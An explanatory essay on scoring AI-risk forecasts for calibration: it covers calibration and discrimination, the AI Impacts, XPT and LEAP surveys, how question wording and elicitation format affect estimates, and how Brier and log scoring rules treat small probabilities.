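# Can individual researchers' risk intuitions about AI be scored for calibration?

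## What it means to score a risk estimate, and why AI risk is hard to score

An AI risk estimate is the probability someone assigns to a harm from artificial intelligence, from an expensive accident to human extinction. Researchers state these estimates in surveys, interviews and papers, and informally call the probability of an existential catastrophe "p(doom)". Scoring an estimate means comparing it with what later happens. Weather services have long scored their forecasts this way, and in the 2010s large forecasting tournaments did the same for predictions about elections, protests and commodity prices. Those tournaments also identified superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy. Scoring estimates of AI catastrophe is new, and people disagree about whether it can work for the largest risks.

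Suppose one researcher puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, and real disagreements run wider. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero. What outcome would show that either of the first two researchers is a bad judge of risk?

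### Calibration, discrimination and resolution

Skill at estimating probabilities has two parts, calibration and discrimination, and a person can have one without the other. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happens. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the events that do not. In the invented example below, three forecasters give probabilities for the same 100 events, 20 of which happen.

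| Forecaster | Stated probability | Number of questions | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Ben | 5% | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Ben | 80% | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Cleo | 30% | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Cleo | 95% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

Ana has perfect calibration, but she knows only the overall rate, so she is little use to anyone who wants to know which events to prepare for. Ben separates likely events from unlikely ones and gives both groups the right probabilities. Cleo sorts the events exactly as Ben does, but her probabilities are too high, and events she gives a 30% chance happen only 5% of the time. Someone who knew Cleo's record could lower her numbers to match Ben's, but no such adjustment would make Ana's forecasts show which events are more likely. An AI researcher could be like Cleo, ranking the dangers well but overstating the probability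 of each.

To fill in the last two columns, somebody has to decide what happened. Resolution means settling a forecasting question by criteria fixed in advance. (Statisticians also use the word for a component of some scoring formulas.) Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, explain that without such criteria, forecasters with opposite views interpret an ambiguous question differently, and each can later claim to have been more accurate.

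### A single estimate has no calibration

Every percentage in the table's last column is a share of a group of events. A single forecast of 10% can't be compared with such a share, because the event either happens or does not. Calling a researcher's 10% estimate for AI extinction "badly calibrated" is therefore meaningless until the critic says which other forecasts to group it with. The estimate may still be a bad one if it contradicts the researcher's other estimates or rests on a mistake about how AI systems work. Critics can raise these objections to the reasoning today.

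One outcome does give some evidence about which researcher had the better probability. Suppose an onlooker starts out giving each of the two a 50% chance of having the right number. Extinction would be 100 times as probable on the worried researcher's number (0.10) as on the sceptic's (0.001), so an onlooker who saw it should side almost entirely with the worried researcher, but no onlooker would be left. Humanity being alive in 2100 has a probability of 0.90 on the worried researcher's number and 0.999 on the sceptic's, a ratio of only 1.11. After more than seventy years of waiting, that outcome should raise the onlooker's confidence in the sceptic from 50% to about 53%.

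Survival is stronger evidence against a risk estimate when the estimate is close to 100%. If Yampolskiy's 99% came with a date, humanity's survival past that date would favor LeCun's estimate of zero over Yampolskiy's by about 100 to 1. Most researchers' estimates are well below 99%, so survival will provide very little evidence about their accuracy.

### Why extinction from AI resists scoring

Extinction can happen at most once, so forecasts of it can't build up a track record the way daily weather forecasts do within a year or so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes the same problem for a milder one-time event, the arrival of AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It finds that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". Pooling an extinction estimate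 with the same person's other forecasts helps only to the extent that the person reached all of them in a similar way. If someone forecasts next year's test scores by extending a trend line, but estimates extinction risk by weighing arguments about the goals of future machines, their record on test scores covers only the first method.

Forecasts of AI risk also take a long time to check. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, observe that the most policy-relevant questions may take decades to resolve, by which time it may be too late to act on the answer. Slow feedback also keeps forecasters from learning from their mistakes, and it may change what they are willing to say. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts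 for the long run but unremarkable ones for the short run. They read this as consistent with people looking for confirming evidence when there is less danger of an embarrassing result. Another possible explanation is that anyone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should give low numbers for 2024 and high ones for 2100. But that doesn't explain why the same believers also overestimated how high other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk would be.

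Small probabilities also make AI risk estimates hard to score. Ezra Karger, an economist and research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, said in an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He said most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. The wording of a question can also have a very large effect on the estimates. A commenter under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a passage in its full report about a survey of the public. In that survey, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by a factor of a million, which is much larger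 than the gap between the two researchers. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff, and guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less prone to it, though nobody in the discussion could say how much less.

Small risks can sometimes be estimated usefully. When the institute asked about extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, Karger reported that experts gave 0.004% and superforecasters gave almost exactly the same figure. Forecasters can work out a base rate for asteroid impacts from the geological record, but they have no such record for AI, and the two groups' estimates for AI differed by about a factor of eight.

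The last obstacle is that a scoring rule that rewards honesty on ordinary questions does not reward it on the question of extinction. Suppose a sponsor promises the two researchers a payment in 2100 that depends on their accuracy. The payment can be made only if people are still alive, in which case the correct answer to the extinction question is "no". A researcher therefore earns the most by reporting a probability of zero, whatever they believe. Reputation creates much the same incentive, since nobody would be left to criticise a sceptic who was wrong about extinction.

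Some critics conclude that risk estimates should play no part in government. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe the estimates as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, takes their objection to cover forecasts of long-run, unique or rare events in any system that is not purely physical, but defends putting probabilities on such events. (She disclosed that she worked for Metaculus, a forecasting platform.) Karger argues that policymakers act on some implicit forecast anyway, so it is better to write it down where others can dispute it. That seems right, but it only justifies stating the estimates, and some kind of test is still needed to give people a reason to believe them.

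### Skill proxies and outcome proxies

Nobody can score forecasts on the ultimate question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, in time to be useful, so researchers look for questions that resolve sooner to score instead. They use these questions in two different ways.

A skill proxy is a near-term question used only to test how good a forecaster is, so its subject hardly matters. For example, in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people what hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost in 2024. The answer has no bearing on AI risk, but it helps show who is good at forecasting. Using skill proxies to judge forecasts of human extinction from AI assumes that skill at two-year questions carries over to eighty-year ones. Michael Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser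 and points out that nobody knows whether it does. Big Think, an online magazine, quotes an estimate that it will take 10 to 20 years even to begin to find out.

An outcome proxy is a near-term question whose answer should change one's estimate on the ultimate question. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend clusters of early-warning indicators, each strongly correlated with the long-run outcome but only weakly with the others, so that each adds new information. They also describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance, in that questions that resolve quickly and cleanly tend to have a debatable link to the catastrophe. Scoring forecasts on these questions doesn't test that link, so a researcher can forecast an indicator correctly and still be wrong about what it implies for the long-run outcome.

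A question can seem relevant to AI risk but fail to distinguish between groups that disagree about extinction. In a May and June 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Yet in the institute's earlier work, superforecasters gave lower estimates of extinction risk than experts did. When the two groups give nearly the same probability, they will get nearly the same score whichever way the question resolves.

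### Where the estimates come from

Most of the numbers in this debate come from three sources of data, which differ a good deal in what can be scored.

The largest is the survey series by the research group AI Impacts, which wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 round, with 738 respondents, and the 2023 round, with 2,778. In 2023, AI Impacts asked all participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Each participant also answered one of three direct questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Depending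 on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

When asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances in general, 47% of respondents gave the higher numbers. The top of that range, 51%, came from respondents whose question was limited to humans failing to control advanced AI, even though this narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one that contains it. The two groups were separate random samples, so individuals need not have contradicted themselves, and the four-point gap may be chance. Still, the narrower question did not draw a smaller share of high estimates, as logic suggests it should have. The surveys offer little for scoring individuals because the question that everyone answered has no end date, and each person gave forecasts for only four of the 39 AI tasks.

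The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, had far fewer participants and asked much more of them. Its 169 participants forecast alone at first, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning throughout and could earn money for persuading others, though few changed their minds. Everyone answered the questions on extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

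Sources disagree on how many of the 169 participants were superforecasters and how many were experts. The institute's series page, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But Grace and colleagues, who cite the tournament for comparison, count 88 superforecasters behind its figures on AI extinction, more than the page's total of 80. The page almost certainly swaps the two numbers, which would make the correct split 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

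In the XPT, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The median was 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risk and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general. The often-cited figures of 6% and 1% are for extinction from any cause, and Karger confused the two pairs once in the interview. The AI experts' median is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%, because they were only some of the 59 experts from the three fields. The makeup of the groups also matters. Commenters on the institute's announcement cited figures from the full report showing that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also cited dropout rates of 51% for the experts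 and 19% for the superforecasters.

The XPT recorded the same people's answers to both short-run and long-run questions. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The next batch is due to resolve in 2030.

The same institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to build such a record. Since June 2025 it has surveyed 339 experts every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues drew the experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, aiming for the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Forecasters see the resolution criteria before they answer, some questions resolve within months, and part of the pay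 depends on accuracy. In most earlier surveys pay did not depend on accuracy, and few of the specialists had a forecasting record. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts on AI risk, lists that among its limitations.

LEAP's headline risk figures, from the 2026 survey, are for a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gives such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

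| Source | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Published AI authors | "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | None ("in the long run") | 5% |
| XPT, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT, 2022 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12% |
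| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity, if progress is slow | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% |

The figures in the last column can't be read as one series. LEAP's 10% is for a much less extreme event than the XPT's 3%, and it assumes rapid progress, which the average LEAP expert in 2025 gave a 23% chance. Even the rows about the same event come from experts who were chosen differently. The XPT's AI experts gave the death of a tenth of humanity a 12% chance with no condition attached, which is higher than the chance LEAP's wider panel gave it assuming rapid progress.

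## Turning a worry into a question that can be resolved

Many worries about AI, such as "AI will help amateurs make bioweapons", are stated too vaguely to be marked right or wrong. To score estimates of that danger, somebody has to turn the statement into a question that specifies an event, a threshold, a date and who will judge the outcome, and each of those choices leaves out part of the original worry.

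### Rewriting one worry

To turn the worry that AI will help amateurs make bioweapons into a question that can be resolved, the question writer first has to define the event. "Amateurs" could mean people with no biology degree and no paid laboratory experience, and "make bioweapons" could mean releasing a disease agent they produced themselves. This leaves out trained biologists who get help with a step outside their specialty, which may be the more realistic danger. "Help" is harder to define because it depends on what the attacker could have done without AI, which no investigator can observe. The question writer will probably settle for "used an AI chatbot in preparing the attack", which also counts attackers who learned nothing from the chatbot that they couldn't have found in a textbook.

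A threshold of 1,000 deaths fits the seriousness of the worry, but over a few years the answer will almost certainly be "no", whoever is right about AI. Lowering it to one death makes a "yes" more likely but moves the question further from catastrophe. A plot that the police stop in time doesn't count under either threshold.

Forecasters may also overlook where a threshold lies. For its extinction questions, the XPT set the threshold at 5,000 survivors. A commenter under *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), a post on the Forecasting Research Institute's plans, calculated that this means losing 99.99994% of humanity. He guessed that many forecasters were really estimating the chance of losing 99% to 99.99%. A 99% loss would leave about 80 million people alive.

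Suppose the deadline is the end of 2030. A researcher who expects the first attack in 2033 would answer "no", and so would one who thinks an attack will never happen. Asking about several dates helps tell them apart, but the later questions take longer to resolve.

Last comes the judge. A court or a government can only report what investigators find out and agree to publish, so the question leaves out attacks that nobody solves and chatbot use that nobody discovers. Investigations are slow, so the judge also needs some time after the deadline. The result might read:

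> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, will a person with no biology degree and no paid laboratory experience, who used an AI chatbot in preparing the attack, release a biological agent that kills at least one person, according to a court judgment or government report published by 31 December 2031?

Disagreements about this can now be settled. But a researcher could be right that chatbots make such attacks much easier and still see the question resolve "no", because very few people attempt one.

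Another way is to ask about skill instead of attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks. One group had the internet. The other also had several large language models (the systems behind chatbots) from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results came in, the institute asked forecasters to predict the main outcome as a percentage. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks in the time allowed, compared with 6.6% of the group without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

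Because the trial has a comparison group, it can measure whether AI helps, which the attack question could not. But it leaves out the intent to kill, the release of the agent and every model that came out later. The trial is still the better question for scoring, since it resolves soon and the answer is a number. However, a good forecast of its result mostly shows that the forecaster understands novices in laboratories, and much less about whether they understand terrorists.

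### How wording changes the answer

Even a carefully defined event gets different estimates depending on how a survey asks about it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave about half the respondents fixed dates, 10, 20 and 40 years away, and asked for the probability that such machines would be feasible by then. They gave the other half fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17. Fixed dates had also produced later estimates in 2016 and 2022. The 2023 survey's headline date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

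An individual's score could therefore depend heavily on which version of the question they were randomly assigned. If such machines arrive in 2048, 25 years after the survey, the people who saw fixed years will look too cautious about AI progress, and the people who saw fixed probabilities will look too bold.

About 7% of respondents also misunderstood the task, giving at least one set of probabilities that fell as the deadline moved further away. Those probabilities can't be right, because anything feasible within 10 years is also feasible within 20. Grace and colleagues excluded those answers. Anyone scoring individuals would have to decide whether to do the same or count them as bad forecasts.

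The definition of human-level AI had an even larger effect. The same survey also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, about 70 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be at most slightly later than the first. The gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why.

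The survey's task and occupation questions differed in at least two ways. Only the task version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation version, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about the hardest cases might well have led them to give later dates, but we can't tell from the survey because no group answered the occupation question without these preliminary questions.

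AI Impacts' three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

| Cause and time limit | Respondents | Gave 10% or more | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

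Grace and colleagues give the medians as 5% or 10%. The 10% must belong to the question about control, since that is the only group in which more than half the respondents answered 10% or higher. A difference of four percentage points between the first two groups was therefore enough to double the median, probably because people favour round numbers and rarely give answers between 5% and 10%. The shares in the third column are safer to compare.

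The 100-year limit lowered the share of high estimates only from 47% to 41%. Either respondents place most of the risk within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the limit. Organisers of a survey meant for scoring should give everyone the same wording, or compare respondents only with others who saw the same wording. They still need to vary the wording at random for some respondents to find out how much it matters.

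### The trouble with "feasible"

AI Impacts asked when each of its 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. This definition usefully separates what the technology can do from what companies find profitable and regulators allow. But it also makes the question hard to resolve, because a successful demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but a task can also be feasible before anyone has demonstrated it.

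One of the tasks is beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. According to the survey, a top professional has played perhaps 50,000 games, while DeepMind's AlphaGo probably played a hundred million against itself. A lab has little commercial reason to train a Go program on so few games. If none does, forecasters who said "feasible by 2028" and those who said "not before 2040" can both claim to be right. Other tasks, such as writing a novel "good enough" for the New York Times best-seller list, depend on taste. A good enough novel can still miss the list, and one known to be by an AI might make it as a curiosity.

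A question writer can avoid most of this by asking whether somebody has publicly demonstrated the ability on a named test by a given date. This wording misses abilities that labs keep secret or never test. That is usually acceptable for a scored question, as long as nobody later treats a "no" as proof that AI couldn't do the task.

### Letting a panel decide

When a question is too broad for any single test, its writers may leave the answer to a later vote of experts. The LEAP panel's most general question about AI progress works this way. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own.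 The moderate one falls in between. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

The institute first reported these figures, including the 23% chance of rapid progress quoted in the previous section, as the experts' probabilities. They are actually predicted shares of votes, and two critics pointed out the difference in late 2025. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win, and readers can't work out the second number from the first.

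Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. Her average expectation for the vote is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

The institute scores this question by squared error, so answering 26% should give her the best score. If it used absolute error (the distance between forecast and result), her best answer would be 10%, because she thinks there is an 80% chance of that vote. Neither figure is her actual probability of rapid progress, which is 20%. A colleague who thinks rapid progress is impossible, but expects a quarter of the panel to see it anyway, would give about the same answer as she does.

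Few panelists probably did this arithmetic. One superforecaster said he had given his own probability instead, and others probably did too, so the 23% may mix answers to different questions.

The critics also objected to the scenarios. Panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes had no option to choose, and the first version of the report left out the words "best matching". One critic thought the slow scenario was already close to human-level AI. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists believed that scenario had already happened, which suggests that people read the same description in very different ways.

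By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It defended the question itself, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so without a vote there would be nothing to score. Karger added that asking about the panel separates a stubborn member's own opinion from what that member thinks other experts will conclude. He also noted that the error concerned one of 18 questions and didn't affect the report's main findings.

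The defence explains why the institute wanted a vote, but not why it asked only about the vote. One of the critics proposed also asking each expert for their own probability of rapid progress and for the share of the panel that would recognise rapid progress if it came. Only the second answer can be scored. The survey would be longer, but readers would get the experts' own probabilities, which they thought they were getting already. Extra questions can't fix another weakness of votes, which also affects schemes that reward people for predicting each other's answers. If the experts of 2030 share a mistaken view of AI, the forecasters who predicted the mistake will get the best scores.

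### Asking for small probabilities

For the largest harms, many people's estimates are below 1%, where ordinary ways of asking work badly. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes asking medical experts for probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. The experts first marked their answers on a line from 0 to 1, with only the midpoint labelled. They found that the line gave them little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. The researchers also tried lotteries, in which an expert compares the event with a gamble at known odds, but these took too long, and the experts found rare situations hard to imagine as bets. A third method was to picture 100 patients and say how many would be affected. That is easier to imagine, but 100 patients are too few to represent a risk of 1 in 1,000.

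The obvious remedy is to ask for odds, such as "1 in 1,000". In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds. But the odds version also listed the chances of some unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the format and how much from the examples. The survey also doesn't show which estimate is closer to what people believe. Some people may write 5% just to mean "small", and others may choose odds close to those of a lightning strike because they have just read them.

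Odds can also mislead readers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second risk is greater because 700 is the bigger number. It advises keeping the denominator the same and stating the risk in more than one format. For example, a researcher's 0.1% estimate of an AI risk could also be given as "1,000 in a million" next to another risk at "10 in a million".

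Finer scales are another option. *The Improbability Scale* proposes counting powers of ten, so that a probability of 1 in 10 scores 1 and 1 in 100 scores 2. (A probability *p* scores −log₁₀ *p*.) On this scale a birthday falling tomorrow scores 2.6, being struck by lightning within a year 5.4 and winning the Powerball lottery 8.1. The two answers in the public survey score 1.3 and 7.2. The scale makes thousandfold disagreements easy to see, while percentages tend to hide them. However, a higher score means a *less* likely event, which may confuse people in the same way as the 700 does.

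In 2023 the institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters can handle tiny probabilities. Morris describes checking whether forecasters' judgments contradict each other and whether those judgments are accurate in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probability. The institute also wanted to try asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a reference risk such as lightning. A reader suggested starting with the order of magnitude (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say) and then narrowing it down. He also proposed telling people what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% to extinction from biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics is implying that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk, and may want to change one of the numbers.

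These are sensible ideas, but the institute does not appear to have published results from that project. Reference risks especially need testing, because the public survey gives some reason to think that the examples lower people's answers. Researchers could give one group rare examples and another group common ones, then compare their answers.

A newer study with co-authors from the institute did compare formats, though not for tiny probabilities. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities on various topics over a series of surveys. In one format, participants gave probabilities for set values. In the other, they gave values for set probabilities, such as the number the result has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Across 36 questions asked both ways, they found that the second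 format measured people's skill considerably more consistently. In a simulation, it also needed fewer questions to do so.

For AI harms, this suggests asking "what number of deaths has only a 5% chance of being exceeded?" instead of "what is the chance of more than 1,000 deaths?" It also gives some support to the half of the AI Impacts survey that used fixed probabilities, though measuring skill more consistently doesn't show that the earlier dates from that half are right. The study's most extreme probabilities were 5% and 95%, so its results don't extend to risks of 1 in 1,000.

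### How much precision forecasters can use

Finer scales are only worth having if forecasters can use them. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on 888,328 forecasts of world events that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. Almost half of the forecasts were multiples of 10 percentage points, and another quarter were other multiples of 5. The researchers rounded every forecast to the middle of a wider band and measured how much this worsened the Brier score (the average squared error), since rounding would have done no harm if the extra detail had been noise.

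Sorting all forecasts into three bands, roughly "low", "medium" and "high", made the average score 12% worse for participants as a whole and 236% worse for superforecasters. The second percentage is inflated because superforecasters' errors were small to begin with. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 evenly spaced levels of probability. People who had an hour's training in probability, or who had answered more questions, could use more levels. Education and numeracy made no clear difference, so a researcher's mathematical training doesn't guarantee precise forecasts.

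The results for low probabilities matter most for AI risk. When Friedman and colleagues moved every forecast between 0% and 14% to the middle of that band, about 7%, superforecasters' median error rose by 32%. For participants as a whole, the average error rose by 3% but the median fell slightly, which means that many people's fine distinctions near zero added little or no accuracy. The same rounding would turn both a 10% and a 0.1% estimate of AI extinction into 7%, erasing the disagreement. The superforecasters' results suggest that some people can make useful distinctions within the band, at least on questions that close in an average of 76 days. But 11 even levels are about nine percentage points apart, which is too coarse to show whether anyone can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 10,000.

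## Choosing a scoring rule when the probabilities are small

After a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. For probabilities near 50%, the two most common rules, the Brier score and the log score, usually agree about which forecaster did better. Near zero, they can disagree about whether someone who says 10% is a better forecaster than someone who says 0.1%, so whoever keeps the record should choose the rule before the results come in.

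### Why honesty pays under both rules

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He wanted a rule that gave them no reason to do so. His penalty for one forecast is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average penalty over all the questions. (Brier himself added the penalties for "rain" and "no rain" together, which doubles every score. Some authors still do this, so readers have to check before they compare scores from two publications.)

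The log score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. Dropping the minus sign gives a log penalty, measured in nats, for which lower is better, as with the Brier score. On questions with several possible answers, such as AI Impacts' five long-run outcomes for humanity, the log score depends only on the probability given to the answer that came true. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), it is essentially the only proper rule with this property.

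A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Suppose a researcher believes that an event has probability q, and reports p. Her expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the last term, because it doesn't contain p. The squared term is zero if she reports p = q and positive if she reports anything else, so she should report q.

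Her expected log penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is

(p − q) / (p(1 − p)),

which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The penalty therefore falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards, and again she does best by reporting q. Of course, an honest forecast can still be a bad one, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out.

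### Absolute error rewards rounding down to zero

A simpler penalty would be the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, with no squaring. The expected penalty is then

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p.

Under a rule that penalizes the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), a researcher who believes the risk is 1% and reports p expects a penalty of 0.01 + 0.98p. That is 0.0198 if she reports 1% and 0.01 if she reports zero, so she can nearly halve her expected penalty by not reporting what she believes.

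Jolliffe and Stephenson show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that under this rule, anyone whose belief is not exactly 50% does best by reporting 0% or 100%. A worried researcher who puts the risk at 10% and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1% would both report 0%, so their disagreement would not appear in the record.

### What an error near zero costs

Suppose a researcher gives each event in a group a 0.1% chance, and 1% of the events happen. Her average Brier penalty is (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081 higher than if she had said 1%. Saying 50.9% when the true chance is 50% adds the same amount on average, even though that mistake would hardly change anyone's plans and the first makes a danger look ten times smaller than it is.

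On the log score, saying 0.1% instead of 1% adds

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats,

which is nearly 90 times what saying 50.9% instead of 50% adds. The table shows the average extra penalty for several forecasts when the true chance is 1%.

| Stated probability | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
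| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

The Brier penalty depends on the size of the difference between the stated and true probabilities, so if the true probability is 1%, stating 0% is as bad as stating 2%. The Brier score penalizes overstating that risk tenfold 100 times as heavily as understating it tenfold, compared with about five times as heavily for the log score.

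Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that when the true chance is below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance. They illustrate this with a true chance of 0.1%, close to seismologists' estimate for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. Over many such cases, a forecaster who always said zero would score better than one who always said 0.3%.

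Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers this reason enough to abandon the rule. In his example, an event has a 10% chance, one forecaster says 0% and the other says 25%. The Brier score ranks the first higher, although Jewson calls that forecast "a disaster". He admits that his case rests on intuition. The example doesn't show that the Brier score rewards dishonesty, since a forecaster who believes 10% still gets the best expected score by saying 10%. He objects to how the rule ranks people who are wrong. This matters a lot for AI risk, where most of the forecasters being compared must be wrong by a large factor.

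The choice of scoring rule can matter a lot, as the two researchers from the first section show. Suppose they forecast 1,000 less drastic events, one always saying 10% and the other always 0.1%, and 30 of the events happen.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average log penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Worried researcher (10%) | 0.0340 | 0.171 |
| Sceptic (0.1%) | 0.0299 | 0.208 |

The sceptic gets the better Brier score, and the worried researcher gets the better log score. The true rate, 3%, is closer to the sceptic's 0.1% in percentage points but closer to the worried researcher's 10% as a ratio. The two rules rank these forecasts differently whenever between about 2.2% and 5% of the events happen.

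### The price of saying zero

Another advantage of the log score is that its totals have a direct meaning. The difference between two researchers' scores on a question is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. The onlooker in the first section used this ratio to decide which researcher to believe. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that when the events are independent, the forecaster with the best total gave the highest probability to the whole set of outcomes.

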